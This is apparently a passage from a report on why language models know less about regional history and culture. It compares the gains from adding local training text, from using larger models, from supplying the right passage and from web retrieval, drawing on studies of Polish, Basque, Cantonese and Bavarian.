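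*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tests which kinds of text matter for the French of Québec by leaving out one type at a time while holding the training budget constant. Without 15 million tokens of Québec literature, the model's score on regional expressions fell from 33.7% to 28.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which supplied about twice as much text, made no difference. Novels are an obvious source of regional expressions, and the equivalent for national history would presumably be textbooks and local histories.

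The same study shows that judging a corpus by how well the model predicts text can be misleading. The version trained without the literature predicted Québec French better than any other version but scored worst on the expressions.

Text from neighbouring countries is a poor substitute for local text. In the Lithuanian exam study, models built for the Nordic languages did not do well on Lithuanian history. Swedish and Danish websites presumably contain little about the Grand Duchy's law code, so this result is not evidence against adding text about Lithuania itself.

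Training on many languages does not guarantee good results. Romanou and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the multilingual Swiss model, got only 32% of region-embedded questions right in their original languages. But it also got only 41% of region-agnostic questions right, and the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well on both. More parameters normally help a great deal with factual questions, so something other than missing local text probably held Apertus back, perhaps trouble giving the answer as a single letter.

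### Local text or a larger model

A developer with a limited budget could train a larger model on the usual English-centric corpus instead of adding local text. For Polish history, the two approaches have raised scores by similar amounts. Llama-3.1-405b scored 48 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b, with about 50 times as many parameters. Bielik-2.3, which was trained on added Polish text, scored 46 points higher than Mistral-7b-v0.3, with about one and a half times as many.

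For Basque geography and history, a larger model helped more than Basque text. When the questions were in English, Llama 2 70B scored 13 points higher than Llama 2 7B, while Basque text added an average of 5 points. Over all subjects, the text helped more, adding an average of 11 points compared with 8 from the larger model. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that, on 12 tests in Basque, continued pretraining raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.8 to 61.2, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.0 without it.

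Polish history probably benefited more than Basque history because more Polish text was available. Etxaniz and colleagues note that Latxa's developers had already used all the public Basque text that met their minimum standards. The developers could have enlarged the model further, but they could not have downloaded ten times as much Basque text, as the Bielik team did with Polish.

Developers can also train a larger model on local text. Across all subjects, Latxa 70B correctly answered 63% of the questions about Basque topics when asked in English, compared with 42% for Llama 2 7B and 49% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 72%. On geography and history, it scored 78% on the Basque questions and 90% on the world ones, so it still had a gap of 12 points.

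### Giving the model the right page

It is much cheaper to show a model a page than to retrain it. Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, measured how much this helps with facts from small editions of Wikipedia. They compared articles in Cantonese with those on the same subjects in Mandarin, and articles in Bavarian with those in German. Annotators looked for facts in the opening section of the Cantonese or Bavarian article that were missing from the opening of its counterpart, and turned them into 294 and 178 questions. One asks where the name of the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance, comes from. (It comes from the song that goes with the dance.)

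The models received the questions in Mandarin or German and had to write out their answers. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers found one error in a sample of 50 that they checked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received no passage, the opening of the Mandarin or German article, or the opening of the local article, which always contains the answer.

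| Model | Cantonese facts, no passage | With Mandarin passage | With Cantonese passage | Bavarian facts, no passage | With German passage | With Bavarian passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 10 | 69 | 15 | 19 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 18 | 85 | 24 | 25 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 14 | 82 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16 | 21 | 88 | 17 | 20 | 81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 21 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 71 |
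| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 33 | 89 | 23 | 27 | 74 |

On average, the Cantonese passage raised accuracy from 14% to 84%, and the Bavarian one from 19% to 71%. No increase in model size raises accuracy nearly as much. Llama 3.1 8B with the Cantonese passage was right more than four times as often as Llama 3.1 70B without it.

This result also doesn't distinguish missing facts from poor recall, but it shows that these models can use a local fact once they are given it. The questions require little historical reasoning, so testing that would require harder ones.

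Suppose researchers repeated the experiment with matched questions on Polish and world history and gave the model every fact it needed. In the earlier formula, where a correct answer requires both the fact and the reasoning, *k* would then be 1 for both groups, and the remaining gap would be

*r*<sub>world</sub> − *r*<sub>Polish</sub>.

If the gap persisted after supplying the passage, it would mean the model was worse at reading or reasoning about Poland. The passage might be in a language the model reads poorly, or might depend on things every Polish reader knows, such as which king a chronicler means by a nickname. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be missing or poorly recalled facts.

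Pei and colleagues have some evidence on this, though it isn't limited to history. Only about 36% of their articles concern the regions where people speak Cantonese or Bavarian. The others cover subjects such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect. When given the local passage, Qwen2.5 72B gave answers that were slightly closer to the reference answers for the local articles than for the whole set, so local subjects were apparently no harder for it to read about than others.

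The language of the passage may still matter. The models made nearly twice as many mistakes with Bavarian passages as with Cantonese ones, and Pei and colleagues suspect that the models read Bavarian less well. The German reference answers were also much longer, which may have made the marking stricter. Translating the Cantonese passages into Mandarin changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points, so reading Cantonese was not much of an obstacle.

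### Searching for the page

In practice, nobody hands a chatbot the right page. A search program has to find it first, a method known as retrieval. If the search finds the right page for a share *s* of the questions, and the model's accuracy is *a* with that page and *b* without it, its overall accuracy is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

If accuracy is 84% with the relevant text and 14% without it, as in the Cantonese averages, a search that finds the text nine times in ten gives 77% overall, and one that finds it four times in ten gives 42%. A model could therefore use pages about France and Lithuania equally well and still score 35 points lower on Lithuania because the search engine finds fewer of the Lithuanian pages.

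Real searches for local facts have raised scores much less than supplying the right page did. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, 261 of them on history and collective memory. Without retrieval, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the history questions with 68.5, followed by GPT-5.5 with 52.5. Among the other models, some of which were also tested with a standard web search, GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points from searching, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. *MSQA* does not break down the web search results by subject, so the gains on history might have been larger or smaller.

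In another comparison, searching in the original language raised the score from 21.1% to 25.9%. Translating the question into English without searching helped almost as much (25.5%), and doing both gave 25.8%. Searching in English was unlikely to help much, because Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

Annotators had to link to a reliable source for each answer, so every answer was online when they wrote the question. The failures must therefore come from not finding the page or not using it properly. Chen and colleagues blame both, citing local sites that search engines index poorly and models that misread what the search returns. They do not report how often the search found the right page. The Cantonese and Bavarian results suggest that finding the page is the harder part, but the comparison is loose. Chen and colleagues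 also reviewed questions that were easy for their trial models and replaced some, which probably made the final set unusually hard for a search engine too.

A better search engine could fix some of this. A museum or national library could also give a chatbot direct access to its collection, so the chatbot would not depend on a general web search.

### Facts that nobody has put online

Neither retrieval nor further training can supply a fact that exists only on paper. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for answers to 50 Basque questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had answered wrongly. According to their item-by-item list, the answer was easy to find for 15 questions and difficult for 19, often because it took several searches or a search in Basque. They found no correct answer for the other 16, which include questions about the founding year of the La Vizcaya factory and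 the century of the oldest known Basque text on paper.

Some of those answers may be online where search engines can't find them, such as in scanned books without searchable text. Others may exist only in archives. If the names of the villagers tried after the attack at Kražiai survive only in a handwritten court file, somebody would have to digitise the file before a developer could add them to a corpus or a chatbot could look them up. Until then, a wrong answer about them wouldn't be evidence about the model's memory or reasoning.

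Small editions of Wikipedia contain less unique material than their size suggests. Pei and colleagues kept only the article pairs in which the local version was longer than its counterpart, which left about 5% of the Cantonese pairs and 4% of the Bavarian ones. Among the Bavarian pairs they inspected, more than half of the articles were close translations from German, and only 19% had distinctive content, compared with 60% for Cantonese. These numbers leave out subjects that only the local edition covers and short articles with a single unusual fact. But a developer who added the whole Bavarian Wikipedia to a corpus would mostly be adding facts already available in German.
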